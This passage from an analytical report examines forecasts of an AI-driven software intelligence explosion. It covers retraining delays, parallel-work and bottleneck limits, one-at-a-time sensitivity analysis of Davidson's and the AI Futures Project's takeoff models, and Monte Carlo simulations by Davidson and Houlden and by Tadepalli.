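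Forecasts may also be too optimistic because of how they measure past progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. If those gains came from human expertise, they can't continue in the same way once AI has surpassed the experts. Forethought answers that data in many fields is already close to the best that people can provide. It considers it plausible that progress in those fields hasn't slowed, in which case the effect is probably small. The factor of two is a judgement that no measurement directly supports.

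Data could have a larger effect before and after the explosion than during it. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of how skilled researchers choose their projects, so a lack of data may delay the full automation of AI research. After the explosion, AI would still need to learn most other jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in a job could record about 300 years of experience in four months, and guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year. A forecast needs to include that time if it ends with an automated economy rather than with superhuman AI researchers.

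### Parallel work

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds a limit on how many researchers can be useful at once, which the growth equation leaves out. Even if a robot factory hired every engineer in the world, its productivity wouldn't double in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

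AI research has similar limits, because experiments take time and AI researchers must avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell therefore sets effective research effort to the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools and organization can use.

If those tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard models are right. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

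A modest lag can greatly lengthen the time needed to reach a tenfold pace. With λ = 1 and β = 0.72, that time was 23 months. Suppose the number of AI researchers who can usefully work together doubles only eight times for every ten doublings of software efficiency. If this limit applies from the start, N rises from 3.6 to 12.5, and reaching a tenfold pace takes more than six years. If the number of researchers doubles only seven times, progress doesn't accelerate.

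The shortest forecasts are the most vulnerable because they assume research can deliver a doubling in weeks or days. With an r of 3, a λ of 1 and a first doubling of one month, ten doublings take about 80 days. But if each doubling requires three week-long experiments in sequence, no doubling can take less than 21 days, and the ten take about 220. This limit has the same effect as a minimum training time, and it would remain even if companies never had to retrain a model. Better software could lower it by shortening experiments or reducing how many have to run in sequence.

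Automated researchers should be easier to organize than people. They can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately, and they don't need years of training. Trammell expects this could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, which would help at the start of an explosion but wouldn't remove the limit. They could also get smarter, which would speed up research without enlarging the workforce. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a million copies may explore fewer ideas than a million different researchers would.

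Trammell claims only that forecasts of an explosion's timing are incomplete without these limits, not that the limits will delay it. Hardly anyone has measured them. In one proposed experiment, researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to make a small language model's training more efficient, and record the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit rises.

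### Tasks that resist automation

If AI speeds up most of a job, the remaining tasks take up a growing share of the time. If people still had to do 5% of the work in a research project, it would finish only 20 times as fast even if AI did the rest instantly. To reach Chan and colleagues' tenfold pace, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, and a hundredfold pace would require at least 99%. Tadepalli notes that economists therefore emphasize full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

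These ceilings assume that every task is essential. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows bottlenecks to vary in strength. How much AI speeds up research then depends on the share of tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In AI research, telling good ideas from bad ones might be one slow task. Two of the AI researchers in the interviews thought this would hold AI back more than coming up with ideas would.

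Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that slow tasks don't prevent an explosion if AI keeps taking them over fast enough. The work left to people limits the pace at any moment, but the limit rises as AI takes over more of that work. In the example, the pace can keep doubling if the share of work left to people keeps halving, from 5% to 2.5% and so on.

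One model covers several research sectors, where progress or automation in one raises productivity in the others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of tasks elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

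In that simulation, the economy and its other technologies also grow, so the figure isn't a forecast for a software intelligence explosion. The simulation shows that modest automation outside software could be enough, but it takes the levels of automation as given. It therefore doesn't estimate how soon AI will master the last tasks in software research, and the reply to the bottleneck argument depends on how soon that happens.

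In models that start at full automation, slow tasks only delay the start. In models that start earlier, they lengthen the explosion itself.

### Retraining compared with the other limits

As long as training runs can keep getting shorter, retraining makes an explosion up to 1 + λ times as long, which is 1.4 times if λ is 0.4. A constant data handicap might double the duration, and together they would make it 2.8 times as long. Limits on experiments, scale and parallel work could have a much larger effect because they can push progress below the threshold for acceleration.

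Those limits also change how much time retraining adds. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, retraining roughly doubles the time to infinity. If r is 1.4, it adds about two years to an explosion that would otherwise take 25 months. If the other limits reduce r to 1.1, it adds about six years to an explosion that would otherwise take six.

Some of the limits overlap, so forecasters shouldn't simply multiply the delays. A company that shortens its training runs by using less compute for each can also run more experiments the size of its latest model, which eases the compute shortage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that progress across the field can amplify itself when companies share improvements, even if no single company could achieve this alone.

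| Assumption | How it slows progress | Effect on duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Better methods help only after a new training run | **Slope:** up to 1 + λ times as long if runs keep getting shorter. With a minimum length, progress can accelerate but not become infinite in finite time | Rough figures for today's runs, none for how short they could get |
| Compute for experiments | Labour grows but chips don't | **Slope** if σ is 1. **Possibility** if σ is below 1, since acceleration eventually ends unless experiments get cheaper | Estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 from the same 27 observations |
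| Methods that depend on scale | Some improvements need larger training runs | **Slope,** because r falls by about half. **Possibility** if that takes r below 1 | Experiments and extrapolation for pre-training, little for post-training |
| Data | AI has to create data better than any that people can provide | **Date:** probably no more than twice as long, if the handicap stays constant. May also delay full automation | Arguments and one forecaster's judgement |
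| Parallel work | Some experiments must wait for others, and large groups are hard to coordinate | **Slope** if coordination lags behind the workforce. **Possibility** if it lags too far | Almost no measurements |
| Tasks that resist automation | The slowest tasks come to dominate | **Date** of full automation. **Possibility** if AI never masters some essential tasks | Economic models with assumed rates of automation |

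## Changing one assumption at a time in the large takeoff models

Large takeoff models have dozens of inputs, and the simplest way to find out which ones matter is a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. The analyst runs the model with every input at its central value, then reruns it with each input in turn at the low and high ends of its range, keeping the others at their central values. The inputs that change the result most rank highest.

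Testing a low and a high value for each of a model's 30 inputs, one input at a time, takes only 61 runs, including one with every input at its central value. Testing every combination of low, central and high values would take more than 200 trillion runs.

An input can rank high either because the result responds strongly to it or because the analyst gave it a wide range. For a fair ranking, every range should reflect the same degree of confidence, such as the 10th to the 90th percentile of what the analyst believes. Changing every input by the same percentage shows how strongly the result responds to each one, but doesn't account for some inputs being far more uncertain than others.

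### Two inputs that interact

Suppose a company does a month of research, trains a new model for T months, and then repeats the cycle. Each cycle doubles software efficiency once, and after N doublings a cycle takes half as long. (N here already includes the extra doublings that retraining requires.) All the cycles together take

(1 + T) / (1 − 2^(−1/N)) months

| | T = 1 month | T = 3 months | T = 6 months |
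|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | 7 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| N = 5 | 15 months | 31 months | 54 months |
| N = 10 | 30 months | 60 months | 105 months |

With central values of 5 and 3, a one-at-a-time analysis covers only the middle row and column. It gives a range of 14 to 60 months and misses the corners, where the duration is as short as 7 months or as long as 105. N ranks slightly above T because it moves the result by 46 months and T moves it by 39. If the range for T went up to nine months, T would rank first.

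The analysis also doesn't show that the effect of T depends on N. Lengthening the first run from one month to six adds 17 months if N is 2 and 75 months if N is 10. With this formula, the analyst could avoid the problem by reporting ratios, because the longer run makes the process 3.5 times as long whatever the value of N.

However, ratios don't help near a threshold. If methods that depend on scale halve r, an r of 3 falls to 1.5 and progress still accelerates, but an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7 and progress doesn't accelerate. An analyst who tested the halving only at r = 3 would conclude that it merely slows the explosion.

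### Davidson's distance and speed

Davidson built a much larger model for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and described it in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). In this model, takeoff lasts from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks until it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably use AI for a task within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson calls AI that can do all these tasks artificial general intelligence (AGI).

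In the model, takeoff time is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective training compute needed to go from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AGI. Davidson's best guess is a 10,000-fold increase, or four factors of ten, but he considers anything from one to eight factors of ten possible.

The evidence for this distance is weak. The training run for OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, or about five factors of ten in total. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest only about two factors of ten.

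The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run. Without help from AI, Davidson expected it to grow about fivefold a year at first, while companies devote a rising share of the world's chips to one run, and about 2.5-fold a year later. That averages half a factor of ten a year, so a distance of four factors of ten takes eight years. Half that distance would take only two or three years, because companies could cover much of it by moving chips into the largest run.

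The full simulation adds further bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff from eight years to 14. It also lets AI take over research and other work gradually. If AI automates half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Abundant AI labour on the automated half raises output further, but under Davidson's central assumption about bottlenecks, the total gain can't exceed eightfold. This gradual automation shortens takeoff to five years.

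The next table gives the time from 20% to 100% in five scenarios. AGI is easier to reach in the early scenario and harder in the late one. The aggressive and conservative scenarios set the model's other inputs to values that make takeoff fast and slow, respectively.

| Scenario | With AI automation | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 5.0 years | 14.0 years | 2.8 |
| Early AGI | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 4.5 |
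| Late AGI | 15.7 years | 63.6 years | 4.1 |
| Aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 2.3 |
| Conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years | 1.7 |

The aggressive and conservative results differ by a factor of almost 70, but many inputs change at once between them, so the comparison doesn't show which inputs matter. The effect of automation also depends on the other inputs. Davidson summarizes it as a speed-up of about 2.5 times, but in the last column it ranges from 1.7 to 4.5.

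### Which inputs ranked highest

Davidson then moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. According to the summary from Coefficient Giving, these inputs mattered most for the length of takeoff, in descending order:

1. How much effective compute it takes to train AGI.
2. The distance between 20% and 100% of tasks.
3. How much researchers lose by working in parallel, which is what λ measures.
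4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other cognitive work.
6. How strongly the tasks left to people hold research back.
7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer.

In the simple models that start at full automation, the returns to research largely determine how long the explosion lasts. They rank only fourth here because the ranking depends on the outcome measured, and Davidson measures an earlier period, when spending, hardware and the share of automated tasks are also growing.

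Changing just one of the top two inputs can also produce combinations that existing evidence rules out. If AGI needed 10^28 operations and the distance were six factors of ten, 10^22 operations would be enough for AI that could do 20% of tasks. Companies had already completed a training run about 300 times that size by 2023, yet Davidson put the share of tasks that AI could readily automate that year below 1%.

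Changing λ without changing the returns to software research causes a similar problem. Davidson defines the returns so that historical data determine only their product with λ, which on one estimate is 2.5. If λ falls from 1 to 0.5, the returns have to rise from 2.5 to 5 to fit the same data. Leaving them at 2.5 cuts the product to 1.25, which the data don't support, and so exaggerates how much λ matters.

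Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the online version, calls the analysis "superficial". The analysis was still useful for locating disagreements, because readers could enter their own values for the few inputs near the top and see how much their conclusions changed.

### A shorter takeoff that ends later

In Davidson's model, shrinking the distance between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI makes takeoff faster but delays AGI. Suppose AGI needs 10^36 operations with the methods of 2020. AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs 10^32 operations if the distance is four factors of ten, but 10^34 if it is two, so it arrives later when the distance is shorter. Until it arrives, AI contributes little to research or to the economy, so progress towards AGI depends on people for longer. This delay outweighs the time saved by the faster takeoff.

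The result depends on which requirement is held fixed. Davidson fixed the requirement for AGI. If the requirement for AI that can do 20% of tasks stayed at 10^32 instead, shrinking the distance to a factor of 100 would lower the requirement for AGI to 10^34, and AGI would come sooner. An analyst therefore can't vary the distance alone, because the start or the end has to change with it.

Davidson's central dates now look too late. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and that updating these inputs moves his model's median date for AGI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

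### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released its own model in December 2025. The model uses the same equations throughout, but different parts of them matter in each of three stages. AI first learns to automate coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself without needing people.

The forecasters estimate when the coding stage will end by extending a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a software task can take a skilled person before the model usually fails at it. The forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need and convert it into a level of effective compute. As effective compute rises towards that level, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks. Doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing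 less of another, so coding speeds up most when few tasks still need people.

Code is useful for research only if the company has chips to run experiments. The model combines coding labour with experiment compute using the same substitution formula as Whitfill and Wu. Its central value of ρ is −0.155, inside the range of −0.2 to 0 that Forethought considers likely. Because ρ is negative, research speed has a ceiling however many coders there are, but the forecasters are very unsure how high it is. Their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200 times.

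The other ingredient is research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies it by the rate at which the company can run experiments:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The growth equation from the simple models converts research effort into improvements in software efficiency. Better software raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste.

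The forecasters measure taste in standard deviations among human researchers. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI moves up this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold rise in effective compute. An AI three times as far above the median as that top researcher would have 3.7³, or about 50, times the median researcher's taste, before applying the model's upper limit. Nobody has data on taste that far beyond the human range, so this part of the curve is extrapolation.

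### What moves its takeoff

In the group's published sensitivity analysis, the input that most affects the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence is how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute rises. The median simulated run takes about five years. Unfavourable values for several other inputs can push it beyond six and a half:

- how much better the top human researchers' taste is than the median researcher's
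- how good the first Automated Coder's taste is
- how much research slows with a tenth of the experiment compute
- how far unlimited coding labour can speed up research
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how far AI must surpass the best researchers before it matches top experts in nearly every field

The speed at which taste improves ranks first because its central value is close to a threshold. Suppose that taste is the only thing improving, with no extra chips and no further gains from coding. With the median values, each doubling of effective compute then doubles taste 0.248 times, while β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.315. Each doubling in the pace of research takes

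2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the one before, so progress slows. If taste improved 27% faster, the two numbers would be equal, and with any further increase progress would accelerate.

Progress would also accelerate if top researchers had more than about 5.3 times the median researcher's taste, instead of 3.7 times, because AI's taste rises along the human scale. Two smaller changes would be enough together, such as a gap of 4.4 times and AI taste that improves 13% faster. Testing each of these smaller changes separately would not show acceleration.

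Takeoff may be fast even when taste alone can't sustain acceleration, because the model also includes growing numbers of chips and some continuing gains from coding.

Both lead forecasters expect a shorter takeoff than the model's five years. Lifland's median is two years and Kokotajlo's is one and a half. Lifland's main reasons are that AI could also speed up chip production and the wider economy, and that research could shift towards work that needs less computing power. The model leaves out both possibilities, so changing its inputs can't show how much they matter. Lifland judges that what the model omits shortens the median by about three years.

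### Training time and experiment time

The AI Futures Model has no input for the length of a training run. It assigns fixed shares of the company's chips to training, experiments and automated coders, and calculates effective training compute from the current software efficiency at every moment. A better training method therefore improves the AI at once, as in the simplest models. One of the developers did discuss the length of training runs when considering how a company should divide its chips between training and experiments. The developer noted that software efficiency at the start of a run is probably what matters, but that it depends on earlier decisions and using it would make the equations much harder to solve.

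The group's earlier *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025) dealt with time differently. It estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next with fixed computing power for training, then divided that time by an AI speed-up that rises between the milestones.

| Step | People alone (median) | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
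| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

The speed-up estimates account for time spent waiting for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times as fast but make research only about five times as fast, mainly because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to interpret them. For the superhuman AI researcher, adding up the separate benefits gave a speed-up of 417 times, which they considered too high. Two methods based on surveys of AI researchers gave 26 and 24, so Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25. An analysis that varies only this input should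 cover the disagreement between methods as well as the uncertainty within each.

Training runs barely appear in the forecast. The last step, to superintelligence, takes a median of 0.16 years, or 58 days. If that step needed a new 100-day main training run, the run alone would take longer than the median for the whole step. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that companies in their scenario generally don't retrain from scratch after the superhuman coder, although they sometimes distil a model (train a new one on its outputs) before continuing with a new approach.

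The newer model is an improvement because it replaces the guessed speed-ups with a formula and lets computing power grow. But it limits research by the amount of compute available for experiments, not by how long each experiment takes. Kokotajlo lists such limits on serial speed among the things that need more thought. If each discovery depended on the results of the last experiment, extra chips would speed up research only by making each experiment faster.

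### The shape of the curve

The sharpest public criticism of the group's work concerned its forecast of when AI would automate coding. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), part of the same scenario as the takeoff forecast, extends METR's time-horizon trend to predict when a superhuman coder will arrive. The trend can continue exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The blogger titotal argued that the choice of curve affected the forecast more than the data did.

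Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. The horizon then becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it started. The next table gives the time needed to reach two different horizons:

| Required increase in time horizon | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 50 months | 33 months |
| One-million-fold (20 doublings) | 100 months | 44 months |

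An error of a factor of 1,000 in the starting horizon or the required one shifts the date by more than four years on the exponential curve, but by less than one year on the superexponential curve. The superexponential curve reaches infinity at almost the same date whatever horizon METR measures. A one-at-a-time analysis on that curve would therefore make the measured horizon look unimportant and the forecast look robust, when the robustness comes from the choice of curve.

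Lifland had already revised the forecast in May 2025 after earlier feedback, lengthening the timeline somewhat and adding an appendix on how much the assumption of superexponential growth matters. In reply to a similar complaint, Lifland agreed that the group should have made the importance of that assumption clearer, but denied trying to hide it. The forecasters also argue that they have to rely on judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

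The AI Futures Project defends the curve itself on theoretical grounds. It argues that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, its time horizon must at some point become infinite, which an exponential curve never does. This is a good argument that the trend will eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't show whether the bend has begun or how sharp it will be, and the forecast dates depend on both.

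The 2025 AI Futures Model lets users change the shape of the time-horizon trend. With Kokotajlo's other values unchanged, an exponential trend delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it had recently, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030. The choice of curve therefore affects the date about as much as the choice of which measurements to trust. The forecasters' earlier model was less sensitive to the curve. With its median values, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 on the superexponential trend and in September 2028 on the exponential one.

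### What varying the inputs can't test

A sensitivity analysis changes the numbers in a model's equations but not the equations themselves, so it can miss large effects. Between the AI Futures Project's April and December 2025 models, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder on the superexponential trend moved about five years later. Only about two of those years came from new estimates of the inputs and slower projected growth in computing power and staff. The rest came from changes to how the model worked, including one year from treating experiment compute as an input to software progress. Correcting a bug in how the older model filled in AI's speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder also contributed.

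Kokotajlo similarly concludes that disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about the values of the inputs.

To test the form of a model, forecasters have to replace part of it and run it again, as switching between curves does for the time horizon. The equivalent test for retraining would make the AI's abilities depend on the software that existed when its training run began. In the growth equation with Chan and colleagues' values, letting the AI improve only once every 100 days made a million-fold gain take about three times as long. Adjusting the AI Futures Model's existing inputs can't reveal that effect, because T isn't one of them.

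## Sampling all the assumptions together

Changing one input at a time leaves out cases where several inputs are high or low together. A Monte Carlo simulation includes them. The analyst gives every input a range and a distribution, which specifies how likely each value in the range is. Thousands of times, a computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the model and records the result. The analyst then counts how many runs ended in a particular way.

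If 60% of runs end in a fast explosion, the 60% is a share of the combinations drawn from the analyst's ranges, not a measured frequency. Only someone who accepts both the equations and the distributions can treat it as a probability. More draws don't improve the equations or the distributions. With 200,000 draws, chance typically moves a share near 50% by only about 0.1 percentage points, but a badly chosen range distorts the result as much as it would with 200 draws.

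The shape of the distribution also affects the results. Suppose full automation makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast. A log-uniform distribution treats every doubling as equally likely, so half of the draws are above 8. A uniform distribution with the same end points puts 80% of them above 8.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden draw four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High | Distribution |
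|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |
| p, how many times the pace doubles when research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |

Each run then goes through a short loop:

1. Divide three months, the recent doubling time of software, by the initial speed-up. This gives the first doubling time.
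2. Double the software and add the doubling time to the clock.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r−1)), which shortens it if r is above 1 and lengthens it if r is below 1.
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limits of software.
5. Go back to step 2.

With every input at its median, the first doubling takes 11 days. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, a year of progress corresponds to eight software doublings, and the limits are 88 doublings away. Progress speeds up by about a third over the first 15 doublings. By then r has fallen to 1, and progress begins to slow. The run completes 24 doublings, or three years of progress, in a little over seven months. By the end of the first year it has completed about 35, or a little over four years of progress.

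Across all the draws, the results are:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round these to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. For scale, they note that GPT-2 came three years before ChatGPT, and the model behind ChatGPT came three years before OpenAI's o3. They convert the median forecast from AI 2027 into their own units and get about ten years of progress in 13 months. Roughly 20% of their draws are faster than that.

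### Where the 60% comes from

Fitting three years of progress into one takes 24 doublings of software in that year, six times the recent pace. The initial speed-up alone is above six in 60% of the draws. The next table shows the same comparison for all four results.

| Result | Average speed-up required | Draws that start at least that fast | Draws that achieve the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
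| 10 years in one year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in four months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in four months | 60 times | none | 12% |

The best-known result, the 60% in the first row, therefore mostly reflects the range assumed for the initial speed-up, which rests largely on researchers' guesses. If that range were 1 to 16 instead of 2 to 32, only 35% of the draws would start fast enough, compared with 85% if it were 4 to 64.

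The feedback loop matters much more for the four-month results. No draw starts 60 times as fast as recent progress, so every run that fits ten years of progress into four months must accelerate to do so. The close match for ten years in one year is a coincidence. In 40% of the draws, software reaches its limits in less than ten years of progress, which rules out the result, but acceleration adds enough other draws to make up for those lost.

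Someone who doubts that r is above 1 can therefore still accept a probability near 60% that three years of progress will happen in one year. For example, if r is 0.9, the initial speed-up is 16 and the other inputs are at their medians, progress slows from the first doubling on, but three years of progress still take only a little over eight months.

### How far software can improve

The distance to the limits of software is the least certain input. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden first compare AI training with human learning. They put a person's lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations and assume that the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 to train. The gap is four orders of magnitude, and they allow for a range of two to six.

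Davidson and Houlden then list seven ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people. The largest gain could come from more data, because the brain may get far too little for its size. They think this could improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better data might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Multiplying all seven ranges gives a gain of 4 to 14 factors of ten. They cut the upper end to 10 factors of ten, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as a year of progress.

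One commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper asked why it put the gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm at 3 to 30 times, and not 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the figure. The commenter also worried that readers would take the formal presentation as evidence for the forecast. Davidson agreed that the 3-to-30 estimate was especially ungrounded. It was added after a reviewer pointed out that such improvements might exist, and the numbers came from asking various people to guess. Davidson conceded having "probably underestimated the extent of this uncertainty" and thought a much wider range, with more weight on really dramatic explosions, would be fair.

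Davidson did not see this as a flaw in the model, arguing that a good model should give a wide range of answers about the size of an explosion if nobody knows where the limits are, and that this one is simple enough for readers to trace how each input affects the result. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it doesn't make the 20% figure reliable. When Davidson raised the upper end of the range by six orders of magnitude, the share of draws with at least ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The share with at least three years hardly changed, because even the nearest limits in the original range leave room for six years of progress.

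One of Davidson and Houlden's main conclusions is that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year unless there is a major paradigm shift. This conclusion also depends entirely on their estimated range for the limits. No draw allows more than 16 years of progress in total, so the simulation couldn't have produced 30 years of progress in one year.

### Where training time enters

The length of a training run is not one of the four inputs, but Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time. In an appendix, they also test a variant that uses the rule from Forethought's note on retraining, which replaces N, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace, with N + 1.

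| Result | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 56% | 57% |
| 10 years in one year | 17% | 19% |
| 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% |

(The figures without retraining differ slightly from the main results, as one would expect from a fresh set of random draws.)

Oddly, adding a slow step makes the fastest outcomes slightly more common, probably because Davidson and Houlden also apply the rule in reverse. When progress slows, companies have time for longer training runs, which make up for some of the slowdown. This effect is large near the limits of software. If r has fallen to 0.1 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes 1.7 times as long as the last if retraining is included and 6.5 times as long if it isn't.

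Longer runs would probably help at that stage. But the test combines a delay while progress accelerates with a benefit while it slows, so the nearly unchanged percentages don't show that the delay is small. To find out whether it is, Davidson and Houlden would have to apply the rule only while progress is accelerating.

The variant also uses N + 1, which ignores the ideas used up in making training faster. Accounting for them replaces N + 1 with (1 + p) × N in this model. At the median values, N then rises from 20 to 26 instead of 21. This larger increase would probably still have little effect on the 60%, which depends mainly on the starting pace. It would have more effect on the four-month results, which depend on acceleration.

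Including a realistic first training run would change those results even more. At the median starting pace, software doubles about nine times in 100 days, and each doubling immediately improves the AI researchers in the simulation. If those improvements had to wait for a 100-day run, the first better model would arrive after most of the four months had passed.

A variant starts from today's AI and lets the speed-up grow over five years, from 10% to the maximum drawn for that run. In this variant, 32% of runs have ten years of progress in one year, up from 17%. But Davidson and Houlden also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits three years further away, because this simulation starts when software is less advanced. They think these changes explain the increase, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of a gradual start alone.

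### Inputs that belong together

Davidson and Houlden draw all four inputs independently. They discuss the objection that r and p are not the most basic quantities in the model. Since r = p/β, drawing a high p without changing r implies a high β, meaning that ideas get harder to find more quickly. They reply that the historical evidence is about r. If that evidence points to an r of 2 and p turns out to be high, β must also be high. This is a good reason to draw r directly, and doing so avoids combinations that contradict the data.

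The initial speed-up and p are a harder case, because both depend on how much research relies on labour as opposed to experiments. One of Davidson and Houlden's own methods for estimating the initial speed-up makes the connection explicit. In it, 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, speed up software progress by

30^(αλ) × 30^α

where α is the weight of labour in research and αλ is p. Their central values, 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, give a speed-up of 15. If λ stays at 0.6, the lowest p in their range implies a speed-up of about 4, and the highest implies about 230. Yet the simulation is as likely to combine the highest p with a speed-up of 2 as with one of 32. Drawing the two together would produce more runs that both start fast and change pace quickly, and more that do neither.

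### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli uses Monte Carlo simulation to ask whether progress would accelerate at all. The model separates two kinds of improvement that Davidson and Houlden combine. The first, efficiency, is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computation on tasks it can already perform. The second, capability, is the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

Both improve with the level of technology, A. Efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). An explosion requires

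r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

where λ and β have the same meaning as in the growth equation. Here σ measures how easily more work on one research task makes up for less work on another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

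The σ in the capability condition describes how strong the human bottleneck is. If σ is zero, halving the share of tasks left to people doubles the most research that unlimited AI labour could produce. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, halving that share multiplies the maximum by about six.

Nobody can observe A, so Tadepalli rewrites both conditions in terms of growth rates:

r_E = g_ν/g_R and r_C = k·s·g_h/((1−σ)·g_R)

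| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth of efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5- to 7.5-fold |
| g_R, growth of research input | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9- to 3.2-fold |
| g_h, growth of AI's time horizon | doubles every 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| s, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| k, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

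(The formulas use continuous growth rates, so 2.5-fold a year enters as its natural logarithm, 0.92.)

The capability condition relies on METR's time horizons. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, a longer horizon automates more research, and k determines how much more. At the central value of k, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. That value comes from only 15 tasks, all of which took people more than four hours. Lowering the threshold to one hour gives a k of 0.52, the bottom of the range.

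The central values give an r_E of 1.07 and an r_C of 3.45. Tadepalli then draws all six inputs 200,000 times:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli states that it is not the probability of an explosion. The evidence is noisy and describes past AI development. Tadepalli is more confident in the result that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. This result doesn't depend on whether either value is slightly above or below 1.

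### How the efficiency estimates disagree

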